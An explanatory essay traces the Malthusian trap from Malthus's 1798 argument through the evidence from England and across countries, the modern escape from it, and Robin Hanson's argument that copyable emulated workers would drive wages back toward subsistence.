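# The Malthusian trap, the escape from it, and its return in arguments about copyable AI workers

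## Malthus's argument and how well it fits the world before 1800

The Malthusian trap is a state in which population growth brings income per person back to its earlier level after any rise. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist who published the argument in 1798. Historians and economists use it to explain why thousands of years of invention before 1800 seem to have left ordinary people little richer. Some economists now argue that if workers were software that anyone could copy, their numbers would grow until wages fell to the cost of running one more copy. That argument relies on Malthus's reasoning, so it matters how well his reasoning describes the past.

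### The Essay and its critics

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued against two writers who expected human life to keep improving without limit. William Godwin, an English political philosopher, thought that reason would one day make government unnecessary and that people would share their property freely. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, expected progress to come from science and education. Malthus answered that population growth would prevent such lasting improvement. If everyone had a comfortable living, he argued, they would marry earlier and raise more children, until they could no longer live comfortably.

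According to Malthus, population doubles every 25 years when nothing holds it back, a rate he took from North America. He assumed that food production could rise every 25 years by at most the amount the land had produced at the start. After 225 years, population would have doubled nine times and food production would have risen by nine equal steps, so the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. Malthus did not expect any country to reach that ratio. He used the arithmetic to show that something must always be holding population down, and he divided the possible causes into preventive and positive checks. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, chiefly when people put off marriage because they cannot afford a family. Positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, raise the death rate.

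The more durable part of the book describes a cycle. Suppose a country grows just enough food for seven million people and its population rises to eight million. Food becomes more expensive, and wages fall because more labourers are competing for the same work. Poor couples delay marriage, and the population stops growing. Labour is now cheap, so farmers hire more of it to plough new land and manure existing fields, until there is enough food again. Then people marry younger and the cycle repeats. Malthus thought earlier writers had missed the cycle because wages usually come to buy less food without falling in money terms.

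The first edition left little room for hope because it counted every check on population as a form of misery or vice. The much longer second edition of 1803 added a check that was neither, "moral restraint", by which Malthus meant marrying late and staying chaste until then. A people that practised moral restraint could keep its wages up without famine or plague. The level at which wages settle therefore depended partly on custom, as it still does in the modern version of the theory.

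Godwin replied in 1820 that Malthus had misread America, where immigration explained much of the growth. The essayist William Hazlitt observed that wheat multiplies faster than people do, so food can also grow geometrically until the land runs out. This undermines Malthus's ratio of 512 to 10 but not his cycle, because Hazlitt concedes that land runs out. Karl Marx denied that any natural law of population existed, and held that capitalism creates its own surplus of workers by replacing them with machines. The objection that has held up best came from Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels in the 1840s. He argued that science also grows geometrically, because it grows in proportion to the knowledge handed on by the last generation. His objection concerns the speed of growth, and English history bears directly on it.

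The economist David Ricardo built the idea into his theory of wages in 1817. He argued that real wages always drift back to the level at which labourers just maintain their numbers, a claim that later writers called the iron law of wages. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both credited the *Essay* as a key influence on their theories of natural selection.

### How the trap works

Modern economists drop Malthus's two ratios and keep two assumptions. Land is a fixed factor, an input whose quantity investment cannot raise, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. And population grows faster when wages are higher. Let output Y depend on technology A, land Z and the number of workers L:

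Y = A · Z^a · L^(1−a)

Here a is land's share, the fraction of output that goes to landowners when competition pays land and labour what each of them adds. The wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker:

w = (1−a) · A · (Z/L)^a

The wage rises in proportion to the level of technology, A, and falls as more workers share the same land. Suppose a = 0.5, there are 100 units of land, and an invention doubles A.

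| | Technology A | Workers L | Output Y | Wage w | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| Just after it | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After population has caught up | 20 | 400 | 4,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The invention doubles the wage at once. Births then exceed deaths until the wage is back at 5 and workers are as poor as before. That takes four times as many workers, because with a = 0.5 the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Landowners end up with four times the rent. If land's share, a, is smaller, population has to grow more to cancel the rise in wages. With a = 0.25, it would have to grow sixteenfold.

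The wage of 5 in this example is the subsistence wage, which means the wage at which births equal deaths. It may be well above what keeps a person alive. *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, is the best-known modern defence of Malthus and gives an English example in the chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition its workers were at subsistence both times. A farm labourer could stay alive and fit for work on two pounds of wheat a day, but his daily wage bought about eighteen pounds in 1400 and about nine in 1650.

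The subsistence wage therefore depends on whatever changes birth and death rates, and Clark accepts the uncomfortable consequences. Plague and filth raise the death rate at any given wage, so they raise the wage at which population holds steady. Good drains and public granaries reduce deaths and so lower that wage. Late marriage raises it by reducing births, and also lengthens lives, because a stable population with fewer births must have fewer deaths.

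Technology is missing from this list, and Ashraf and Galor (2011) show why with a model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. In the model, each child has a single parent, who spends a fixed fraction f of income on children, and each child costs c to raise. Population is steady when every parent has one child, which happens at an income of c/f. Better technology raises the steady population density but leaves this income unchanged.

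### Evidence across countries

Malthus's theory predicts that before 1800, places with better land or technology had more people per square kilometre, but that those people were no richer than people elsewhere. Historical data can test this prediction.

A correlation between technology and population density would prove little, because crowding may itself cause invention. So Ashraf and Galor used the date when each region took up farming, which the population of 1500 could not have influenced. They reasoned that an early start gave a society a long lead in writing, metalwork and transport. For a stricter test they went further back, to the number of wild plants and animals fit for domestication that each region happened to have in prehistory. They measured land quality from soil, temperature and the share of a country that farmers can plough.

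Ashraf and Galor found that, across 147 countries, a 1% longer farming history went with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500, and 1% more productive land with about 0.6% higher density. A stricter test, possible for 96 countries, nearly doubled the effect of early farming, to 2.1%. In the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer farming history went with 1.3% higher density but only 0.16% higher income, and 1% more productive land with 0.58% higher density but only 0.04% higher income. Neither effect on income is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results for the years 1 and 1000 are much the same. Countries whose technology had advanced most between 1000 BC and the year 1 became denser over the next thousand years, but not measurably richer.

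This pattern fits Malthus's argument, but the evidence on income comes from few countries. The margin of error around the 0.16% estimate runs from about −0.1% to 0.4%, so a moderate gain in income could have gone undetected. Too few countries had income data to repeat the stricter test on income.

The quality of the data is a bigger worry. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, warns that for most countries the atlas's numbers before 1500 are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones often estimated a population from their view of how the local economy was doing, so their method may have produced some of the link between good land and dense settlement. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Ashraf and Galor worried that he might have filled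 gaps by assuming that Malthus was right, though Maddison indicated that he had not. Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, makes the opposite complaint, that Maddison assumed technical progress must have made people better off. If Clark is right, the flat incomes are stronger evidence for Malthus, because that assumption would have made incomes appear to rise.

### Evidence from England

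England has an unusually full record of wages and prices, going back to 1209. Clark used it to calculate how much a labourer's daily wage would buy and found almost no gain in six centuries. In 39 of the 60 decades between 1200 and 1800, farm workers' real wages were higher than they were around 1800. The best years fell between 1400 and 1549, after plague had cut the population. Diets followed a similar pattern. Medieval farmers fed their harvest workers, and between 1400 and 1449 grain and pulses made up only 18% of the cost of that food, with drink and animal products making up most of the rest. Farm labourers in the 1790s spent 61% of their food budget on grain and pulses. The comparison probably makes fifteenth-century diets look better than they usually were, since employers had reason to feed people well at harvest.

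Clark extends the claim much further back, arguing that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of 100,000 BC. The evidence for this is thinner. Some wages are known for early farming societies: a day's farm work bought about 15 pounds of wheat in Babylonia before 1600 BC, and about 11 in England around 1800. Foragers had no wages, so Clark uses the diets of twelve foraging and simple farming peoples whom anthropologists studied in the twentieth century. Their median was about 2,300 calories per person per day, against about 1,500 in the families of English farm labourers in the 1790s. But the twelve range from 1,452 to 3,827, so the median depends heavily on which peoples are in the sample, and it is far from clear that they represent everyone's ancestors.

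Even for England, daily wages don't show yearly income unless we know how many days people worked. A series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf suggests that people worked far fewer days a year after the Black Death, and that by the eighteenth century they worked many more than ever before. If so, yearly incomes could grow while daily wages did not, and the fifteenth-century labourer's golden age consisted partly of more leisure. In *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth*, Clark, Cummins and Smith defend the older picture using the occupations listed in probate documents. They estimate that only 60% of English workers farmed in 1560–1579, and the same share in 1653–1660. Because a poor country needs most of its people to grow food, such a low share suggests that England was already fairly well off. The dispute over days worked is still open.

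Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid part of this problem by estimating productivity instead. They solve the wage formula for productivity, A, using the wage, the population and how steeply wages fall as population grows. To find that slope, they use the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and shrank the population by about a third for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, when lords were trying to hold wages down using a statute of 1351. They estimate that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

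England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose. Population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have been earning more. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600. They find growth of about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The date when growth began is a best guess within a range of several decades, and *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) had already used a similar comparison to place the break around 1640. The first half of the model fits the centuries before the break well, because wages depended on the number of people and hardly anything else.

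The second half of the argument, the response of population to wages, fits the evidence less well. Bouscasse and colleagues measure it as an elasticity, the percentage by which population growth over a decade changes when income changes by 1%. Assuming that people always worked the same number of days, they estimate 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12, so the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using the Humphries and Weisdorf series for days worked, they estimate 0.09, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.14, so the effect is distinguishable from zero but small. On the higher estimate, doubling income adds only 6 percentage points to population growth over ten years. After a plague, wages would take 116 years to lose half of what they had gained on the higher estimate, and 354 years on the lower one. Two earlier studies of England put this half-life at 107 and 431 years.

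A force this slow loses to quite modest progress. While productivity keeps growing, wages climb until population growth just offsets it, and the level they reach is above subsistence by a factor of

e^(m/(a·g))

where m is productivity growth per decade, g is the strength of the population response, and a is again land's share. With a = 0.49 and g = 0.09, growth of 3% a decade is enough to hold wages at about twice the subsistence level for as long as the growth lasts. Growth of 6% holds them at about four times. Historians have often cited ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch golden age against Malthus, because these societies stayed prosperous for generations. With so weak a response, the model allows for such periods. Once progress falters wages do sink back, but the descent takes centuries.

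This is consistent with the comparison across countries, because even a slow adjustment is nearly complete after enough time. After a thousand years, a half-life of 116 years leaves almost nothing of an initial gain in wages, and a half-life of 354 years leaves about 14% of it. Countries that took up farming thousands of years apart should therefore have nearly equal incomes, even though wages in any one of them can drift for generations. The trap holds people at subsistence only where technology improves slowly compared with how fast population responds, which is the comparison Engels pointed to. Before 1600, technology nearly always improved that slowly.

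Malthus's theory fitted rather well at the time he was writing. Between 1730 and 1800 English real wages fell slightly even though productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to population growth, from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. When it accounts for days worked, their model reproduces most of that increase from rising incomes alone. Sustained gains in real wages began in the 1820s, while Malthus was still alive.

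## How incomes escaped the trap, and whether the escape can last

A lasting escape from the Malthusian trap requires output to grow faster than population and births to stop rising with income. If only the first happens, population growth eventually catches up and income stops rising. Britain met the first condition by the 1820s. It met the second about fifty years later, when it went through the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that has accompanied rising incomes.

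### Do more people help or hurt?

Malthus thought that better farming came first and population growth followed. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued the reverse, that farmers seldom change their methods until population growth forces them to. Where land is plentiful, a family can clear a patch of forest, farm it for a year or two and leave it for twenty years to recover. As the area fills up, the family has to return before the soil has recovered, and must plough, weed and manure to get a harvest. The land then feeds more people, but in Boserup's model, as Curry and Koczberski describe it, farmers use more labour and use it less efficiently. Population growth can therefore explain how a region came to support a dense population, but not how its people became richer.

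Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, also objects that if need drove invention, people should have invented less as their incomes rose. Over most of history, however, income and the pace of invention rose together. Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas. An idea takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand farmers use it or a million, and one farmer's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and inventions eventually spread to everyone, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

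The model starts from the same production function as before, with technology A, population L and land's share a, and holds the amount of land fixed at one unit. Suppose for now that population adjusts at once to keep income per person at its subsistence level, y. The land then supports

L = (A/y)^(1/a)

people, so population grows 1/a times as fast as technology. If q measures how much each person adds to the growth rate of technology, then

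growth rate of A = q · L

growth rate of L = (q/a) · L

Here the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, unlike in exponential growth, where the rate is constant and every doubling takes equally long.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. Most of the figures come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas that Guinnane criticises. Kremer thought any bias in the atlas worked against the model, and got similar results from three other sets of estimates. The detailed figures for the years before 1500 still deserve little trust, but the overall acceleration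 is hard to doubt, because if the 4 million people of 10,000 BC had grown in number by even 0.1% a year, there would have been nearly 400 billion by 1500.

Acceleration alone doesn't show that population caused it, so Kremer looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Each region had to rely on its own inventions, and the larger ones presumably started with more people.

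| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost their ancestors' skill at making bone tools. The people of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size were irrelevant, the chance of the four regions in the table falling in this order would be one in 24.

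This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is very small, and larger landmasses have other advantages, such as more wild species to domesticate. Ashraf and Galor found that an early start in farming led to denser populations. The model also fits the Americas poorly. When Kremer set it to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicted about a sixth of the American density in the table.

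Kremer explains how faster growth led to higher incomes by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. Technology improves faster as population grows, and income has to rise a little to bring about enough extra births to keep up. But population can grow only so fast. Once technology grows faster than a times the maximum rate of population growth, income per person keeps rising. With a = 1/3 and a maximum of 3% a year, this happens when technology grows by more than 1% a year.

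In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot extrapolated the same accelerating pattern and predicted, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. DeGeurin revisited the forecast a month before that date (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Kremer's estimate, applied to the population of 1960, puts the date in 2023. For a population of 8 billion, it implies growth of about 4% a year, but actual growth is below 1%. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed because births fell as incomes rose. Kremer's full model includes this fall in births, but only as an assumption taken from other research.

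### Why richer parents had fewer children

Oded Galor, the co-author of the cross-country study, worked with David Weil on a model published in 2000 that explains the fall in births. Galor later built it into what he calls unified growth theory. The explanation depends on what a child costs. In the Malthusian model of Ashraf and Galor that cost is fixed, so parents have more children as their income rises. Now suppose that each child instead takes up a fraction t of the parent's working time. Higher earners give up more pay for each child, so the cost rises in step with income, and a higher income no longer means more children. If schooling takes a further fraction e, and parents still spend a fraction f of their income on children, the number of children is

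n = f / (t + e)

If raising a child takes 10% of a parent's working time, a parent who spends 20% on children can raise two. If schooling takes another 10% per child, the parent can raise only one, which is just enough to keep population steady in a model where each child has one parent.

How much schooling parents choose for their children depends on how fast technology changes. Children can learn a trade by watching their parents when methods hardly change, but when methods change quickly, old skills lose their value and education helps people adapt to new methods. Faster progress raises the return to education, so parents have fewer children and school them better. Educated children then speed up progress further. For most of history this effect was too weak to matter, because parents close to subsistence used any extra income to raise more children. As in Kremer's model, population growth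 slowly advances technology to the point where schooling is worthwhile.

The evidence for this account is mixed. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann (2010) found a trade-off between schooling and births across Prussian counties in 1849, before Prussian birth rates fell. But the French birth rate was already falling around 1800, when France had little industry and most children had little schooling, and the English birth rate did not start to fall until a century after the first factories. Many demographers give more weight to imitation, because birth rates fell at about the same time in European regions with very different incomes. If small families spread partly as a custom, higher incomes alone may not keep families small.

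Historians also dispute why Britain was first. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that people in the lower Yangzi, the richest part of China, lived about as well as people in England until the late eighteenth century. In his view, Britain then pulled ahead because it had coal close to its industries and colonies that supplied cotton, sugar and timber, which reduced the demands on its own land. Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British labour was expensive and British coal cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel were profitable in Britain but would have lost money in France or India. Later estimates of Chinese incomes date the gap earlier than Pomeranz did, and other historians dispute how well British spinners were paid. Both explanations fit the acceleration after 1800 better than the slow growth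 that began around 1600.

### Ehrlich, Simon and the wager

Even with fewer births, incomes could fall again if the world ran short of food or materials. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever governments did. Famines that decade killed far fewer. World population has more than doubled since the book appeared, but food production has grown faster. Our World in Data (2025) reports that average crop yields tripled in six decades. The forecast still had consequences. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that the emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies, and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticises a scientific journal's tribute for passing over Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation in India.

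*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is harder to judge. Their computer model linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the standard run, which continued past trends, output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century and then collapses. Critics usually cite a table in the book showing that, if consumption kept growing, known reserves of tin would last 15 years and those of copper 21. Those dates passed without either metal running out, because known reserves include only what mining companies have found so far, and the companies keep looking for more. The predicted collapse can't be fully checked yet, since most of it lies in the future. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that the data up to then fitted several of the model's scenarios about equally well, including one that ends in collapse and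 one in which technology prevents it.

The economist Julian Simon thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that people are the most important resource, because they find ways round shortages. When a material becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle it, look for new supplies and invent substitutes. Simon expected the price to end up lower than before the shortage. Kremer cites him as a source for the idea that more people means more inventors.

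In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich, with two colleagues, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket was higher after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower. All five prices fell, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

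Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, re-ran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment and concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully chosen basket. But Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), scored each metal separately for each decade and found a roughly even split.

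The design of the basket probably explains some of the difference. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 spent on each becomes a total of $500, a gain of 25%, even though the two changes are proportionally equal. Volatile prices therefore favour Ehrlich even when they have no upward trend. Ritchie finds hardly any trend over the long run. The five metals cost about as much in real terms as in 1900, though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports that a wider index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, but has risen modestly since 1950.

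Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, measured prices in hours of work instead of dollars. On that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets up to 2019, and an hour of blue-collar work bought nearly eight times as much of the basket in 2019 as in 1900. This measure would improve even if metals were getting scarcer, as long as wages rose faster than their prices, so it is weak evidence about scarcity. It is better evidence that workers' incomes have so far stayed ahead of the cost of what they need, which was Malthus's question.

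Bradley's *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)* (2023) places the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto of that year in Simon's tradition. Andreessen wants far more energy and a far larger population, which Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) puts at 50 billion.

In more than half of all countries, birth rates are already too low to keep population steady in the long run. This eases the pressure of population on resources that worried Malthus, but it undermines Simon's solution, which relies on more people producing more ideas. In a version of the model that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, each advance makes the next proportional improvement harder, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if population keeps growing too. Kremer matches this version to modern experience by supposing that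 1% population growth sustains 2% growth in technology. By the same equation, progress would slow towards zero if population stayed constant, unless something other than people, such as AI, supplied the ideas.

### Could the trap close again?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the age of rising incomes is a brief exception. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. Hanson thought this impossible because the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. At that pace, income would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about 23,000 years. People may find ways to get far more value out of each atom, but hardly thousands of orders of magnitude more.

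This argument shows that growth must end, but that alone would not bring back the trap, because a population that had stopped growing could live well on a constant income indefinitely. Hanson therefore also argued that population growth will resume. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, have had many more children than their neighbours. He argued that unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, though he expected people to be basically happy at that level.

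A group of 800,000 people growing by 2% a year would number 8 billion in about 465 years, but it grows only if enough of its children keep its customs. Leaving aside early deaths and converts, the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who go on to have equally large families must exceed two. If women have four children each, the group stops growing when half of those children go on to have smaller families, as the people around them do.

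Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled this process by treating family size as something people learn partly from their parents and partly from others. According to Heidi Colleran's review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, large families inevitably take over in the model when children copy their parents closely, even though 80% of the population starts with a preference for small ones. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) criticised the United Nations' population forecasts for assuming that birth rates in rich countries settle near a long-run average. In their own model, children partly inherit their parents' fertility. Birth rates then rise because people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, and world population ends up larger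 than the UN forecasts.

Samuel Arenberg and co-authors (2022) replied that inheritance of this kind does not guarantee growth. High-fertility parents may have too few children who want large families themselves. Birth rates are also falling within the high-fertility groups, some of which no longer replace themselves. Among Hanson's own examples, Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century and far fewer by the century's end, and the birth rate in heavily Mormon Utah has dropped below replacement.

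In the general population, family size is only weakly inherited. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* estimates that people have about 4% more children for each additional sibling, so someone with five siblings would have only about 20% more children than an only child. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, find that the link persists in France but has weakened. In the first of Kolk and colleagues' models, large families take over because children copy their parents' family size much more closely than this. Hanson's argument therefore depends on closed communities, such as the Amish, that keep most of their children and would have to continue doing so for centuries as they grow from a small minority into a large part of society.

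Hanson revisited the essay in a 2024 post on Overcoming Bias. He thought he had been right that cultures had become less varied and faced weaker selection, but that he had failed to notice how much faster they now change from within. He also thought he had paid too little attention to how painful a return to stronger selection might be. The speed of cultural change matters for his forecast because a steady supply of new lifestyles keeps families small in Kolk and colleagues' model. If new lifestyles stopped appearing, high-fertility families could start to become a larger share of the population, but only at the pace of human generations.

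## Minds that can be copied: Hanson's subsistence economy and its critics

Workers who could copy themselves could multiply without waiting for a new human generation to grow up. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined scientists scanning a human brain, working out how each cell or small cluster of cells responds to its neighbours, and running a computer model of the whole brain. They would not need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it. Hanson called the result an upload and later an em, short for emulation. It would respond as the original person would, so it could do that person's job. He assumed that ems would arrive before anyone could write equally capable AI from scratch.

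### One willing lawyer

Hanson's example is an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is high enough, nobody else has to pay, because the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

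Each copy takes on legal work and pushes the wage down a little. She and her copies, who have the same preferences, keep agreeing to more copies until the wage falls to their minimum. Other lawyers must then accept that wage or leave the trade. There are now more lawyers than before, and a large share of them are her copies. The wage falls this far even if most ems refuse to copy themselves, because one willing em can fill every vacancy.

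Wages would fall this way only if the copies competed with each other. A family of copies that agreed to limit its numbers could keep its price up, much as a software company does, unless rival lawyers were also willing to copy themselves. Hanson therefore assumed that at least a few ems would be willing to copy themselves, enough that they could not conspire to hold wages up. Wages would also fall, though more slowly, in trades that no em had learned, because an investor could train one em and recover the cost from its copies. He expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because early ems would lack good bodies.

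### Why copying brings Malthus back

English wages fell back toward subsistence slowly because population responded weakly to wages. An em, by contrast, is ready to work as soon as it is copied, so the number of ems can grow as fast as factories build hardware and lenders finance it. If the English population had responded a hundred times as strongly, productivity growth of 6% a decade would have held wages only 1.4% above subsistence, instead of at about four times subsistence.

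The main objection to Hanson's forecast for humans is that family size is weakly inherited. Copying also removes this objection, because a copy inherits all of the original's preferences, including the willingness to be copied. Hanson expected most ems to descend soon from the few people most willing to work for low pay and most inclined to value life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay.

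Hanson expected competition to remove only the spending that didn't pay for itself, so ems would not become as poor as possible. An em that copied itself recklessly would lose out to one that invested in new skills and took whatever rest kept it productive.

Hanson nevertheless thought that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares in the firms lending to ems could stop working and still grow richer. If governments had to act, he advised them to tax copies instead of banning them, and to give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He acknowledged in a footnote that, if wealth is measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

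### Wages that follow the price of computers

A later paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds a growth model that covers ems and any other machine able to do a person's job:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L = H + U

As before, Y is output and A is technology. M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital. Labour L is the number of human workers H plus the number of machine workers U, so a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. A unit of computer hardware costs P, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or a machine worker.

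While P is high, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make human labour more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once P has fallen far enough, investors put hardware to whichever use earns more, until both earn the same. From then on the wage equals the yearly cost of the hardware,

w = (i + d) · P

where i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computers lose value as prices fall. If prices halve every two years, d is about 35% a year. Suppose the hardware for one worker costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 10%. The wage is then about $45,000. Ten years later the hardware costs about $3,100 and the wage is about $1,400. A machine worker can still pay its way, because its cost of living has fallen just as far, but a human still has to buy food.

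Output grows at the rate

(growth of A + α · growth of H + γ · d) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year and the human population growing by 1.5%. Without machine workers, these values give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can do every job, factories produce labour, which gets cheaper as computers do. Labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth rises to 45%. The third row of the table shows the result if jobs that only humans can do keep an exponent of 0.05.

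| | Exponent on human labour | Growth of output | Output doubles in | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 0.25 | 4.3% a year | 16 years | rises about 3% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 45% a year | 18 months | halves every two years |
| Some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 31% a year | 27 months | rises about 30% a year |

Reserving a fifth of labour's role for humans hardly slows the economy, but it makes wages boom instead of collapse. Hanson includes this case because customers may value being served by a real person. Wages then rise as long as people keep spending a constant share of their fast-growing income on such services. The model assumes this constant share without explaining it.

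In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those in which humans have the smallest advantage. Each job done better raises the value of all the others, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. Rising wages today are therefore not evidence against the model. The change could be quick when it came. In Hanson's example, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

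Hanson's 45% growth rate assumes that computer prices keep halving every two years, however many computers the world builds. To show that such growth was not absurd, he projected past accelerations of the world economy forward, which suggested that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He considered that date very uncertain, and it has passed without any such jump. His result for wages requires much weaker assumptions. Human wages fall below subsistence if machines can do every job and a machine worker costs less to run than a person needs to live.

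### The em economy in detail

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might follow. He guessed that ems would appear within about a century and that their era might last only a year or two. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so that era would feel like millennia to the ems.

Competition would push wages down to near the full cost of hardware. The most gifted ems would earn almost nothing extra, because they would be as easy to copy as any others. In a passage quoted in Caplan's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Most ems would be copies of about a thousand people. Humans would earn next to nothing from work but would own most of the capital at the start and could live off the returns.

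This kind of poverty would leave ems short of time rather than food, since most would live in virtual worlds where a feast costs no more than a crust. How much money an em needs depends on how fast it runs, because running at half speed costs half as much. In his review of the book, *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagines an em with $10 in savings whose hardware costs $100 a year at full speed. At 1% interest, the savings would pay for it to run at a thousandth of full speed for ever. The em could retire, but it would experience only one week every twenty years.

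One reviewer, Peter McCluskey, asked whether wages "near" subsistence meant 1% above it or 50%. Hanson offered a guess in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* (2016). In the United States, workers at the 90th percentile of productivity produce about twice as much as those at the 10th, and he thought this ratio might shrink to 1.1 or 1.2 among ems. That might leave a typical em about two spare hours a day, which he expected most ems to spend competing for status, perhaps at work.

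Hanson's later *Boost For Being Best* gives a less generous estimate. The best family of copies in a trade can ask for extra pay only up to its lead over the second best. If ability follows the pattern of today's wages, that lead is a little over 3%, enough for about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the gaps are wider, like those between the world's richest people, the extra leisure might be an hour. Neither estimate rests on much evidence, but both imply a thin margin.

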